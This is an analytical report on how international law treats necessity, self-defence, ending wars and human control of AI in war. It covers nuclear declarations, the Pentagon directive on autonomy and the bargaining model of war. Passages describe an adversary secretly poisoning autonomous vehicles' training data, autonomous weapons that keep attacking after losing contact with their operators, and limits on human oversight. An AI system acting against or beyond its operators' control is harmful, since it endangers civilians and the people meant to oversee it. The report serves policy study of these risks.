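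The modern plea of necessity appears in Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state can use the plea only if breaking an international obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and if doing so does not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state that helped to create the danger cannot use the plea. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the state making the plea cannot decide alone whether it meets these conditions, and rejected Hungary's attempt to justify abandoning a dam project on the Danube.

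Under Article 26, no excuse in the articles can cover the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that states may never depart from. The Commission names the ban on aggression as one, so an aggressor cannot plead necessity. Bethmann Hollweg's defence would therefore fail today, however desperate Germany's position had been. Some lawyers think necessity might still excuse a small use of force that falls short of aggression, such as a brief raid to rescue hostages, but that would not help a government that wants to fight a war.

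German jurists of the nineteenth century developed a related doctrine for the conduct of war, *Kriegsraison*. They argued that the necessities of war override its rules, so a commander could set the rules aside if this was the only way to escape extreme danger or win. American military tribunals at Nuremberg rejected this in 1948. In the Krupp case, the judges reasoned that states had made the laws of war precisely for emergencies, and that the laws would cease to exist if a belligerent could drop them whenever it thought its position critical. The tribunal in the Hostages case held that armies must obey the rules even if they lose the war as a result.

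These judgments are the clearest rebuttal of the claim that survival overrides everything. They are hard to reconcile with the nuclear opinion, in which the Court called the fundamental rules of humanitarian law "intransgressible" but then hesitated to apply them to a state on the point of destruction.

Military necessity can excuse an act where the rule itself provides for it. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. In 1944 General Lothar Rendulic ordered the devastation of Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. They were not, but the Hostages tribunal acquitted him on this charge because it judged him by the situation as it honestly appeared to him. A commander misled by an AI warning could make the same argument about destroying property. It would not excuse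 a deliberate attack on civilians, because the rule against such attacks has no exception for necessity.

### Leaving the treaty

Some arms control treaties let a state leave if its security requires it. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, and describe the events. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause with 90 days' notice. The state itself decides whether its interests are in danger, so these clauses give more weight to a government's own judgment than Article 51 does.

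A state may renounce the Geneva Conventions of 1949 with a year's notice, but a state at war remains bound until peace returns. Additional Protocol I has a similar delay, so a government cannot leave these treaties when it most wants to. The International Court of Justice observed in 1996 that no state had ever used the withdrawal clauses in the main humanitarian treaties. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and a state that left the UN would still be bound by the ban on force under customary law.

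Governments negotiating a treaty on strategic AI would have to choose between these models. A supreme-interests clause might persuade wary states to join. But three months' notice gives the other members more protection against a country that has to build warheads than against one that only has to let existing software fire without approval.

### AI as a judge of necessity and proportionality

Most scholars judge proportionality in self-defence by what it takes to stop the attack, so a graver threat can justify a larger response. The legal scholar Tom Ruys argues that the more an attack threatens a state's existence, the greater the need to deal with its source. Chris O'Meara, another legal scholar, would even accept overthrowing the attacking government in extreme and very rare cases.

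Another approach compares the response with the size of the attack. The Oil Platforms case of 2003, which concerned American attacks on Iran in 1988, gives it some support. The International Court of Justice found that destroying two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft was a disproportionate response to a mine that had damaged one American warship without killing anyone. Software could make this kind of comparison fairly easily. The approach most lawyers accept is much harder to program, because it requires judging what would be enough to stop the enemy. Roscini doubts that computer code can capture ideas such as "reasonable" and "excessive".

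AI could still inform the people who make the judgment, and Roscini thinks this might raise the legal standard. A state must base its decision on all the information reasonably available to it, and AI would make more available. If a government's own system predicted that sanctions would stop an aggressor, the government might find it harder to argue that it had to fight.

Other scholars argue that better prediction should widen the right to strike first. If a system predicted from a leader's past, psychology and weapons that he would eventually attack a neighbour, removing him early might save many lives. Roscini replies that a forecast is not a certainty, and that even a certain attack in the distant future leaves time for peaceful measures. The second reply is stronger because more accurate software does not weaken it. If AI gives a state earlier warning, the state has more time to negotiate,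 impose sanctions or improve its defences, and so has less reason to claim that force is necessary.

Roscini adds that a system reporting a 90 per cent likelihood of attack would arguably also have to show how it reached the figure. In the Oil Platforms case the Court treated necessity as a strict and objective requirement that leaves states no "measure of discretion". A government that cannot explain its system's output will struggle to meet that requirement.

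### What one alarm can prove

Even a figure far below 90 per cent can come from a system that appears highly accurate. Imagine a tense period in which the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000. A warning system detects 95 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the days without one. Over 100,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 95 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 days. So only 95 of its 1,094 alarms would be real:

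P(attack | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

An alarm therefore means about a 9 per cent chance of attack. The result changes a great deal with the starting assumptions.

| Case | Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance of attack after it |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Alarms from two fully independent systems | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| One alarm, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
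| One alarm in an acute crisis | 1 in 10 | 91% |

A 9 per cent chance of attack does not meet Roscini's strict reading of "imminent", which requires the attack to be unavoidable. It also fails Webster's test, because a necessity is hardly overwhelming when the odds are ten to one that no attack is coming. Bethlehem's factors come closest to permitting a strike, since they allow a government to weigh a low probability against an enormous loss, such as the destruction of its capital. But if a small probability were enough whenever the possible loss was large, nuclear rivals could claim a right to attack each other in almost any serious crisis. No plausible reading of "imminent" permits an attack on the strength of one such alarm. The government may still check other sensors, disperse its forces or call the other side's leaders, since none of these steps involves force.

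If the alarm is for missiles already in flight, the dispute over imminence no longer matters, because a state may respond to an attack that has begun. The government must then decide whether an attack has begun, and the chance that one has is still only 9 per cent.

The 90 per cent in the second row assumes that the two systems make errors independently. If both learned from the same flawed data, the second alarm may add almost nothing. In the last row, the system is no more accurate than before, and the answer is higher only because the government already believed that the chance of attack was 1 in 10. If fear had inflated that belief, the 91 per cent is inflated too, although a leader may mistake it for the machine's independent finding.

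### Wars that start by mistake

Ashley Deeks, a co-author of *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, has since examined who would be legally responsible if an autonomous system started a war by mistake. She imagines a country, State A, that deploys armed underwater vehicles to defend itself.

In her first scenario, the vehicles malfunction, mistake two warships passing lawfully through State A's waters for an imminent threat, and sink them. In the second, State B has secretly corrupted the vehicles' training data. They mistake a State C cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers for a warship about to attack, and fire at it and at a naval centre on State C's territory. In the third, both sides' vehicles follow their training, without malfunction or sabotage, in an encounter neither government foresaw. State A's vehicles approach State B's and scan them with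 sonar. State B's vehicles jam the signal, State A's fire warning shots, and State B's then sink State A's.

There is little law on mistakes of this kind. The Charter could make a state responsible whenever it uses force against an attack that did not exist. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. But the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake of fact, and several other governments seemed to agree. Deeks tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, and that it should train its AI system on enough good data, test it thoroughly and review whether it can comply with the law of armed conflict.

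She thinks a reasonable state would also demand very high confidence in the system's performance, hire hackers to attack it, and test it against rival systems. If governments think reasonableness requires less than this, she proposes that they adopt a higher standard, which she calls "abundance of caution".

Under an ordinary reasonableness standard, State A might escape responsibility in the first scenario if it could prove it had taken proper care, but it would probably fail the higher standard. In the second, State A's responsibility depends largely on whether State B corrupted the data before State A's tests, because the tests should have revealed any earlier corruption. State B could also be responsible for unlawful force if it could foresee that the vehicles might fire. Deeks finds both governments at fault in the third scenario. Such an encounter might have been unforeseeable in 2015,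 but so many states now use these vehicles that both should have prepared for it.

The warning system above shows why Deeks's extra checks matter. A government that programs a machine to fire at every alarm decides its response to all of them in advance, whereas an officer who misreads a radar screen makes a single mistake under pressure. If the government knows that the machine will fire about ten times without cause for every real attack, it cannot honestly claim to be surprised by the first wrongful strike.

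Under a reasonableness standard, however, a war could begin without either government having broken the law. State A's mistake might be excusable, and State B, having lost two warships, might reasonably believe that it was under attack and respond. Deeks suggests that State A should contact State B at once and perhaps share technical evidence of the error, because State B would have no need to use force if it accepted the explanation. But sharing that evidence would require State A to show a country it has just attacked how a secret weapon works.

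### Forecasts of victory and escalation

A government in danger will also want to know whether it can win and whether a limited strike will lead to a larger war. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues against relying on AI for either forecast. Renic takes both tests from the just war tradition, a body of moral thought about when and how people may fight. Neither is a separate legal condition for self-defence. Under Article 51, a small country may resist an invader even if it has no hope of winning, and a limited missile strike needs the same legal justification as any other use of force, however unlikely it is to escalate. The risk of escalation can still affect whether a response is legally proportionate. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice told states to bear in mind the "profound risks" of nuclear weapons when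 judging a response, according to the United Nations summary.

Renic concedes that people forecast wars badly. In February 2022, both Russian and Western experts expected Ukraine to fall quickly. But Renic doubts that AI can solve the problem, because success has no common measure. For Ukraine, it could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. Data on tanks and budgets also leave out morale and luck. During the Vietnam War, American officials counted enemy dead and misjudged how long North Vietnam would keep fighting.

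A forecast can also be correct but too narrow. Renic supposes that an AI system would have predicted a swift victory for NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011. NATO did win, but the country then collapsed. On escalation, Renic fears that working with fast systems will strengthen people's tendency to act when waiting would be wiser, and recommends keeping the process deliberately slow in places so that leaders have time to weigh political, legal and moral considerations.

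These are good reasons not to let a forecast settle the matter, but they do not show that leaders would judge worse with AI than without it, and the record of human judgment that Renic describes is poor. A forecast that is too gloomy can also endanger a state's survival. In 2022, experts wrongly predicted Ukraine's rapid defeat. If its leaders had trusted that prediction, they might have given up a war they had every legal right to fight.

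### What doctrine can establish

Under international law, a state facing destruction may use more force than one facing a border raid, and it may withdraw from some arms treaties. It may not start a war of aggression, deliberately kill civilians, or strike first because of one unexplained alarm. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice left open whether a state could lawfully threaten or use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival is at stake, and governments will probably interpret the opinion to suit their interests.

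We cannot infer from legal doctrine whether leaders will stay within these limits. Governments that use force nearly always claim a legal justification, but the claim is poor evidence of why they acted. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state which defends its conduct by appealing to an exception confirms the rule, even if the exception does not apply. This is a sensible way to decide whether a rule still exists, but it means that a rule can remain law while frightened governments repeatedly break it.

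## Why wars end, and what law and AI change

A war between two governments usually ends when both prefer a settlement to more fighting. Political scientists study this choice with the bargaining model of war, which treats fighting as a destructive way to divide something, most often territory. In the model, the fighting can stop only when the two sides' forecasts of the war are similar enough for them to agree on terms, and each side trusts the other to keep those terms. AI could affect both conditions, and international law limits the terms.

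### The range of possible deals

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars happen when both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would produce and save the cost of fighting. In Fearon's example, two people can either split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

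Now suppose two states, A and B, both believe that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole prize, worth 100, and that each will lose 10 by fighting. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war.

Suppose instead that each government has its own forecasting system. A's system puts A's chance of winning at 80 per cent, and B's system puts it at 50. A now demands at least 70, B will concede at most 60, and the war goes on. If p_A and p_B are the two sides' estimates of A's chance, and c_A and c_B are their costs, a deal exists only if

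p_A − c_A ≤ p_B + c_B, which means p_A − p_B ≤ c_A + c_B.

For a settlement to be possible, the forecasts can differ by no more than the combined cost of fighting on. Past costs do not count, because no settlement can recover them.

| Case | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Cost to each side | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
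| Forecasts agree | 60% | 60% | 10 | 50 | 70 | Yes |
| Forecasts far apart | 80% | 50% | 10 | 70 | 60 | No |
| A's offensive stalls | 65% | 50% | 10 | 55 | 60 | Yes |
| Same forecasts, cheaper war | 65% | 50% | 5 | 60 | 55 | No |

Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same information should reach the same forecast, so something must stop them from sharing what they know. Each has reasons to bluff, because an army that reveals its weak points invites attack there, and a government that admits it is tired of the war will get worse terms.

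*Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (Reiter, 2004) reviews research that treats starting, fighting and ending a war as one continuous bargaining process. Battle results are harder to fake than diplomatic messages. If A's offensive stalls, as in the third row, A learns something B could not credibly have told it, and a deal becomes possible.

### Trusting the other side

Governments may keep fighting even when they agree on the odds. In the first row, both sides put A's chance at 60 per cent. If a year's truce would let A rearm and raise its chance to 90 per cent, A could then demand at least 80, leaving B with 20 or less. B expects 30 from fighting now, so it will refuse the truce unless it places a very high value on a year without fighting, although both sides would gain from a lasting split at 60.

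Fearon calls this a commitment problem, because A cannot bind itself to keep to the deal once it is stronger. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down this way. In the example, any expected shift of more than 20 points, again the combined cost of fighting, is enough to cause a breakdown.

In the model, each state is a single actor, and Fearon deliberately sets aside leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the losses. A ruler who expects to be overthrown after a bad peace may keep fighting even if he fully believes a forecast of defeat.

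### Terms the law refuses

For centuries, the law helped victors to settle, because a treaty signed under threat of force was as binding as any other. The eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui thought this necessary. He argued that if such treaties did not bind, each side could find a secure peace only by destroying its enemy.

*Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen, 2025) describes how international law came to reject gains made by unlawful force. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the United States announced that it would not recognise changes brought about by illegal force, and the League of Nations declared that its members had a duty to do the same. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, makes a treaty void if it was "procured" by the threat or use of unlawful force. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that states must not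 recognise territory taken by force as legally acquired, so an aggressor does not gain title by keeping the land without a treaty.

Article 52 applies only to unlawful force, so a country that defeats an invader in lawful self-defence may impose terms on it. But if the country fights on for better terms after force is no longer necessary and proportionate, its use of force becomes unlawful, and a treaty obtained that way could be void too.

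Rasmussen examined 55 peace agreements concluded since 1945. Sovereignty over territory changed in 24 of them. A boundary commission or later ruling decided 12 of those changes, five were part of the settlement of the Second World War, and four transferred land to newly independent states, which leaves three direct transfers between existing states. In another 14 cases, land changed hands in practice without a change of sovereignty. Rasmussen does not claim that the rule caused this pattern, since wars of conquest have declined for other reasons as well. No international body has invalidated any of these agreements under Article 52.

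### Whether the rule prolongs wars

Suppose that A started the war illegally and held 40 of the 100 beforehand. Every deal between 50 and 70 would then give A at least 10 points of B's territory. On Rasmussen's reading, a treaty that transferred this land would be void even if both governments preferred it to more fighting. The international lawyer Gregory Fox adds, in a post reprinted by Practice Source as *A Legal Framework for a Russia-Ukraine Peace Agreement*, that the whole treaty would be void, including parts that the victim wanted, such as security guarantees or compensation. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, objects that a restrictive reading of the rule prolongs the war in Ukraine.

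The rule can also weaken trust in a settlement. An aggressor that accepts a void treaty cannot be sure a later government will honour it. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, even the Soviet Union repudiated the agreement it had forced on Czechoslovakia after invading in 1968.

The main reply is that the rule makes aggression less rewarding. Without it, A's war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, more than the 40 it already has, so A attacks. Suppose non-recognition, and the sanctions that may come with it, halve the value of conquered land. Complete victory is then worth 40 + 30 = 70, and the war is worth 0.6 × 70 − 10 = 32, so A is better off at peace. Rasmussen makes this argument without numbers and adds that concessions may invite new demands. The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 gave Russia concessions in eastern Ukraine, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

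The same calculation weakens the objection that the rule blocks peace. If fighting on is worth only 32 to A, it should be willing to stop at its old border and keep 40. The rule blocks a settlement mainly when an aggressor expects the penalty to apply to a negotiated gain but not to total victory. A government that plans to install a client regime in the enemy's capital, as Rasmussen says Russia did in 2022, may expect this, hoping that the new rulers will consent to everything.

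Lawyers also disagree about how much Article 52 forbids. *Red lines in a grey zone*, a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, distinguishes a broad reading, under which unlawful force voids any treaty it significantly influenced, from a strict one, under which it does so only if the victim could not refuse. The post favours the strict reading and notes that Ukraine has been able to reject some proposed terms, so a treaty with concessions might be valid. *Could VCLT 52 Block a Peace Treaty Entailing Territory Transfer* (2026) likewise rejects the view that Article 52 absolutely prohibits territorial agreements after a war. The strict reading leaves more room for peace treaties but also restores some of the reward for attacking.

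Negotiators often avoid the problem by leaving the question of sovereignty open. India and Pakistan have had a ceasefire line in Kashmir since 1949, and both maintain their claims. The Security Council might be able to give legal force to a treaty that is void only because of coercion, but not to one that conflicts with a peremptory norm. A coerced state may also choose to comply anyway. In 1981 the US Justice Department advised that the agreements freeing American hostages in Iran were probably void, but President Reagan honoured them.

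Domestic law can be a tighter constraint. Ukraine's constitution requires a referendum to change the country's territory and forbids constitutional amendments under martial law. According to EJIL: Talk!, Ukraine could have separate grounds to contest a treaty that ignored such requirements.

### Forecasts that converge or diverge

Much more has been written about how AI might start or fight wars between states than about how it might help end them. The journal issue that Erskine and Miller introduced in 2026 concerns the decision to go to war, and researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have examined six ways AI could lead to a new war. Most work that applies the bargaining model to AI is also about how wars start. Its arguments should partly apply to ending wars, since the same disagreements can keep a war going, but they are theoretical and don't provide evidence of how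 leaders decide to stop.

Sarah Kreps suggests that artificial general intelligence could improve prediction and reduce misunderstanding between states (*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues). In the bargaining model, that would bring the two sides' forecasts closer together. Karl Mueller, however, points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors often build a theory of quick victory around a new technology. A government that trusts its new system too much will raise its demands.

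Better prediction may also lead governments to hide more. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a finding that countries with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to be involved in disputes with many deaths. This gives some support to the idea that transparency helps prevent such disputes, although countries with satellites differ from others in many ways. The post argues that AI would probably not have the same effect, because governments that want a better deal have reason to create new uncertainty when their rivals find ways to reduce existing uncertainty.

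Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, concludes that AI's overall effect on bargaining is indeterminate, because it can change military power, costs, demands and uncertainty at once. Some AI capabilities work only if the enemy does not know about them, so A may have good grounds for its 80 per cent forecast but be unable to show them to B without losing the advantage. Lower costs of fighting would also narrow the range of deals both sides would accept. In the last row of the table, halving the costs turns a possible settlement into continued war. But Lindsay doubts that costs will fall much, since drones on both sides in Ukraine have contributed to a war of attrition.

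Governments can also be uncertain about what winning would be worth to them. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models two sides that keep escalating until one concedes or disaster strikes. If both start in the same position and both learn more about their own stakes, peace becomes more likely. A side that discovers it has little to gain gives up earlier, and one concession is enough to end the confrontation. If the sides start unequal, better information for only one of them can make peace less likely. The model includes neither AI nor negotiated offers, but it suggests that software could help by clarifying what a war is worth to a government, as well as by predicting who will win.

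### Monitoring and negotiation

Ceasefire monitors have used remote sensors for years. From 2014 to 2022, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe used drones and cameras alongside its patrols in eastern Ukraine, and recorded hundreds of thousands of violations. AI can search images faster than people can, which could ease the commitment problem. In the example above, monitors could miss some hidden shipments as long as they exposed A's rearmament before it shifted the odds by 20 points, while B could still act. But detection is of little use if nobody responds. The Minsk ceasefire there failed even though monitors documented its violations in detail.

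Mediators have also tried AI. In 2020 the UN envoy's office for Yemen used it to consult more than 500 Yemenis online about a ceasefire and the peace process. The software grouped their written answers as they came in, so mediators could see where people agreed. The consultation gathered public views during a civil war, so it did not test whether AI can help two governments at war agree on terms.

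Other ideas remain proposals. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) discusses commitment devices, which either penalise a broken promise or remove the option of breaking it, sometimes only if the other side behaves in a certain way. A government might program its drones to stay behind a ceasefire line for as long as the enemy's did. To rely on this, the enemy would have to inspect secret software and trust that nobody would alter it later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses game theory to study how a state ahead in AI could convince a rival that it will not exploit its lead, for example by limiting its own options or making sacrifices. The aim is to keep the rival from starting a preventive war, but a state that fears its enemy will use a truce to rearm needs similar reassurance.

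Language models rarely agreed to stop fighting in at least one war game. In *Age of LLM* (2026), models playing against each other accepted one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefires. The scoring explains much of this. A win earned three points and an agreed peace earned each side one, so a player with an even chance of winning could expect 1.5 points from fighting on, if a loss earned nothing. A victory also created more points in total than a peace, whereas real war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over.

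### Recalling autonomous forces

After governments agree on a truce, the order to stop still has to reach their forces. Militaries want unmanned systems that can keep working when an enemy jams their communications. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes proposals to give such machines boundaries, abort rules and conditions for continuing or waiting when they lose contact. If those rules tell an underwater vehicle to continue its mission without contact, it might sink a ship days after the truce begins, and the other side could easily take this as proof that the agreement was a trick.

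Each obvious remedy creates a military weakness. An enemy could imitate a signal that orders machines to stop. Permission to attack could expire unless headquarters renewed it every few hours, but then the enemy could disable the whole force by jamming the renewals. A government that fears defeat therefore has a reason to deploy weapons it will later struggle to call back. The United States said in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop in decisions to begin or end nuclear use, but stopping any weapon also depends on the communications link that carries the order.

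International humanitarian law prohibits weapons whose users cannot limit their effects as the law requires, according to a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). The 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines deals more directly with weapons that outlast their users' control. It requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after those who laid them lose control of them, and obliges states to do their utmost to remove their mines when the war ends. Governments could adapt both duties to autonomous weapons by limiting how long weapons may keep attacking after losing contact with their operators, and by requiring each side to disclose, when a truce begins, where its unreachable systems are operating.

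## What governments have declared about human control

No treaty expressly requires that a person decide whether to start, escalate or end a war. Several governments have nevertheless promised some form of human control over AI in war, most firmly for nuclear weapons. Most of these promises are declared policy rather than law. Their wording matters because a promise that a person will decide whether to launch an attack is far stronger than a promise that a person will be involved, which an officer watching a screen might satisfy.

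### Nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. This covers the warnings and intelligence a president relies on and the crews who carry out the order. It is also one of the few official statements about ending the use of nuclear weapons. But the review did not define a critical action, so it is unclear whether the promise covers software that sorts satellite data before any analyst sees it. The review also left open whether a system that detected an error could call off an attack by itself, which would often be safer than waiting for a person.

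Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise in July 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, but did not mention decisions to end that use. Britain's Ministry of Defence also promised, in its own AI policy that year, to keep its nuclear weapons under "human political control" at all times, which suggests control by the prime minister rather than a junior officer. Yet British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so political control can consist of an instruction written years earlier. A government that programmed a response in advance might claim political control in much the same sense, although a British commander still has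 to open the letter and act on it.

French doctrine reserves the nuclear decision to the president, and France's clearest promise about AI's role in that decision is in the joint paper. China made its promise in a 2024 statement with the United States. China has also pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which rules out starting a nuclear war but does not limit the role of machines in its response.

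Russia has not made the same promise. Its nuclear doctrine of November 2024 gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not specify what software may do before or after that decision. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows how much automation this could allow. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) reports that, by most accounts, Perimeter would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody replied, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order. Perimeter did not use AI, and experts disagree about whether the Soviet military ever fully deployed it.

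The other four powers have promised to keep people in control of key decisions about nuclear weapons. Horowitz writes that they have said they will not integrate AI into those decisions, but their promise is narrower than that. A president who orders a launch because an AI system has reported an attack is still in control in the sense they promised.

In December 2024 the US Congress turned part of the American promise into law. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section does not require a person to check the information behind the decision. It is a statement of policy and sets no penalty for officials who ignore it.

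In October 2024 the Biden administration set a stricter rule. Its framework, issued alongside a national security memorandum on AI known as NSM-25, prohibited agencies from removing the human in the loop from critical nuclear actions. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, describes the framework as a set of prohibited uses, high-impact uses needing extra scrutiny, and minimum safeguards. On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which does not mention nuclear weapons.

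The written prohibition apparently lapsed without any announcement that nuclear policy had changed. Section 1638 remains law, and Trump may have restored the rule in a classified annex he ordered at the same time. Because the annex is secret, any such rule could guide American officers but not reassure Russian or Chinese officers.

Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, a Senate committee approved a draft defence act for 2027 that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft leaves out one senator's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. It also does not cover the decision to stop. Senate Democrats blocked the whole bill in July in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to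 Reclaim Its Oversight*. Senator Tim Kaine, quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine*, still expected Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending.

### American rules for weapons and targets

For ordinary weapons, the main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and last publicly revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

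The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although a Pentagon official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under it an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". It classes a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself, and it sets out how officials should review such weapons before developing and fielding them. A commander who activates a weapon in a chosen area may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approves the individual attacks. Michael Horowitz, who wrote the strategic stability article and was the Pentagon official responsible for the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

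The deputy secretary of defence may waive most of the directive's review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. The directive does not cover cyber tools or systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research organisation CSIS, argues that officials still apply the directive to drones and munitions and overlook the software that assigns their targets. The paper's proposed definition would cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would bring more war-room software under the directive, but not a system that only advises a president to go to war.

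Classification also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons that can act alone count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A government in danger could change how it uses such weapons far faster than it could build new ones.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg News obtained the document and reported its contents in June, in an article republished by NDTV. The doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It predicts systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which this report calls a human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

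The passage is in a chapter about the future, so it neither authorises such a system nor shows that one exists. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may be true of current systems, but the doctrine shows that military planners do not regard the arrangement as permanent, citing the need to keep up with an enemy.

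Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. Tan wrote on 24 July that the update was still pending. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon has since issued it. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for autonomous forces is due to begin operating by October 2027, but did not mention a new directive. The Pentagon could have revised the directive without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

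The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. Annual review suits a fast-moving technology, but it gives other governments little reason to rely on any particular version. The White House requires military AI to be controllable and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, a definition that a human on the loop would meet.

Even an unchanged policy may have little effect on the people who build the systems. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches these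 principles had filled three of its ten posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten officials are a small sample, some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had at least begun to follow the principles. The principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction, so the survey is better evidence of how officials treat declared policy than of how they treat formal rules.

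### What other governments say about conventional war

Britain opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. Limits set by designers might count as part of that involvement. Florence Parly, then France's defence minister, said in 2019 that France refused to entrust life-or-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond all human control. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee accepted the use of partly autonomous lethal weapons, on conditions that include limits set by commanders.

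In a 2021 position paper, China called for weapon systems to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. A 2022 Chinese paper listed five features of weapons China considers unacceptable, including the absence of human control throughout a mission and the impossibility of stopping the weapon. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, a manufacturer could avoid the category by adding an off switch. Russia has accepted in papers for UN talks that people should control autonomous weapons, but insists that each state should choose the form of control.

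The United States has also tried to gather support for common principles. Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy first appeared in February 2023 with a clause on human control of nuclear decisions. The version that governments began endorsing that November omitted it. Under this version, states should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train operators to guard against automation bias, and keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Horowitz counts 60 endorsing countries, but China and Russia are not among them. The declaration creates no legal duties and has no inspectors.

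All these statements concern how states use weapons during a war. A government could follow them all and still start a conventional war, or reject a good peace offer, because it trusted unreliable software.

### Washington and Beijing

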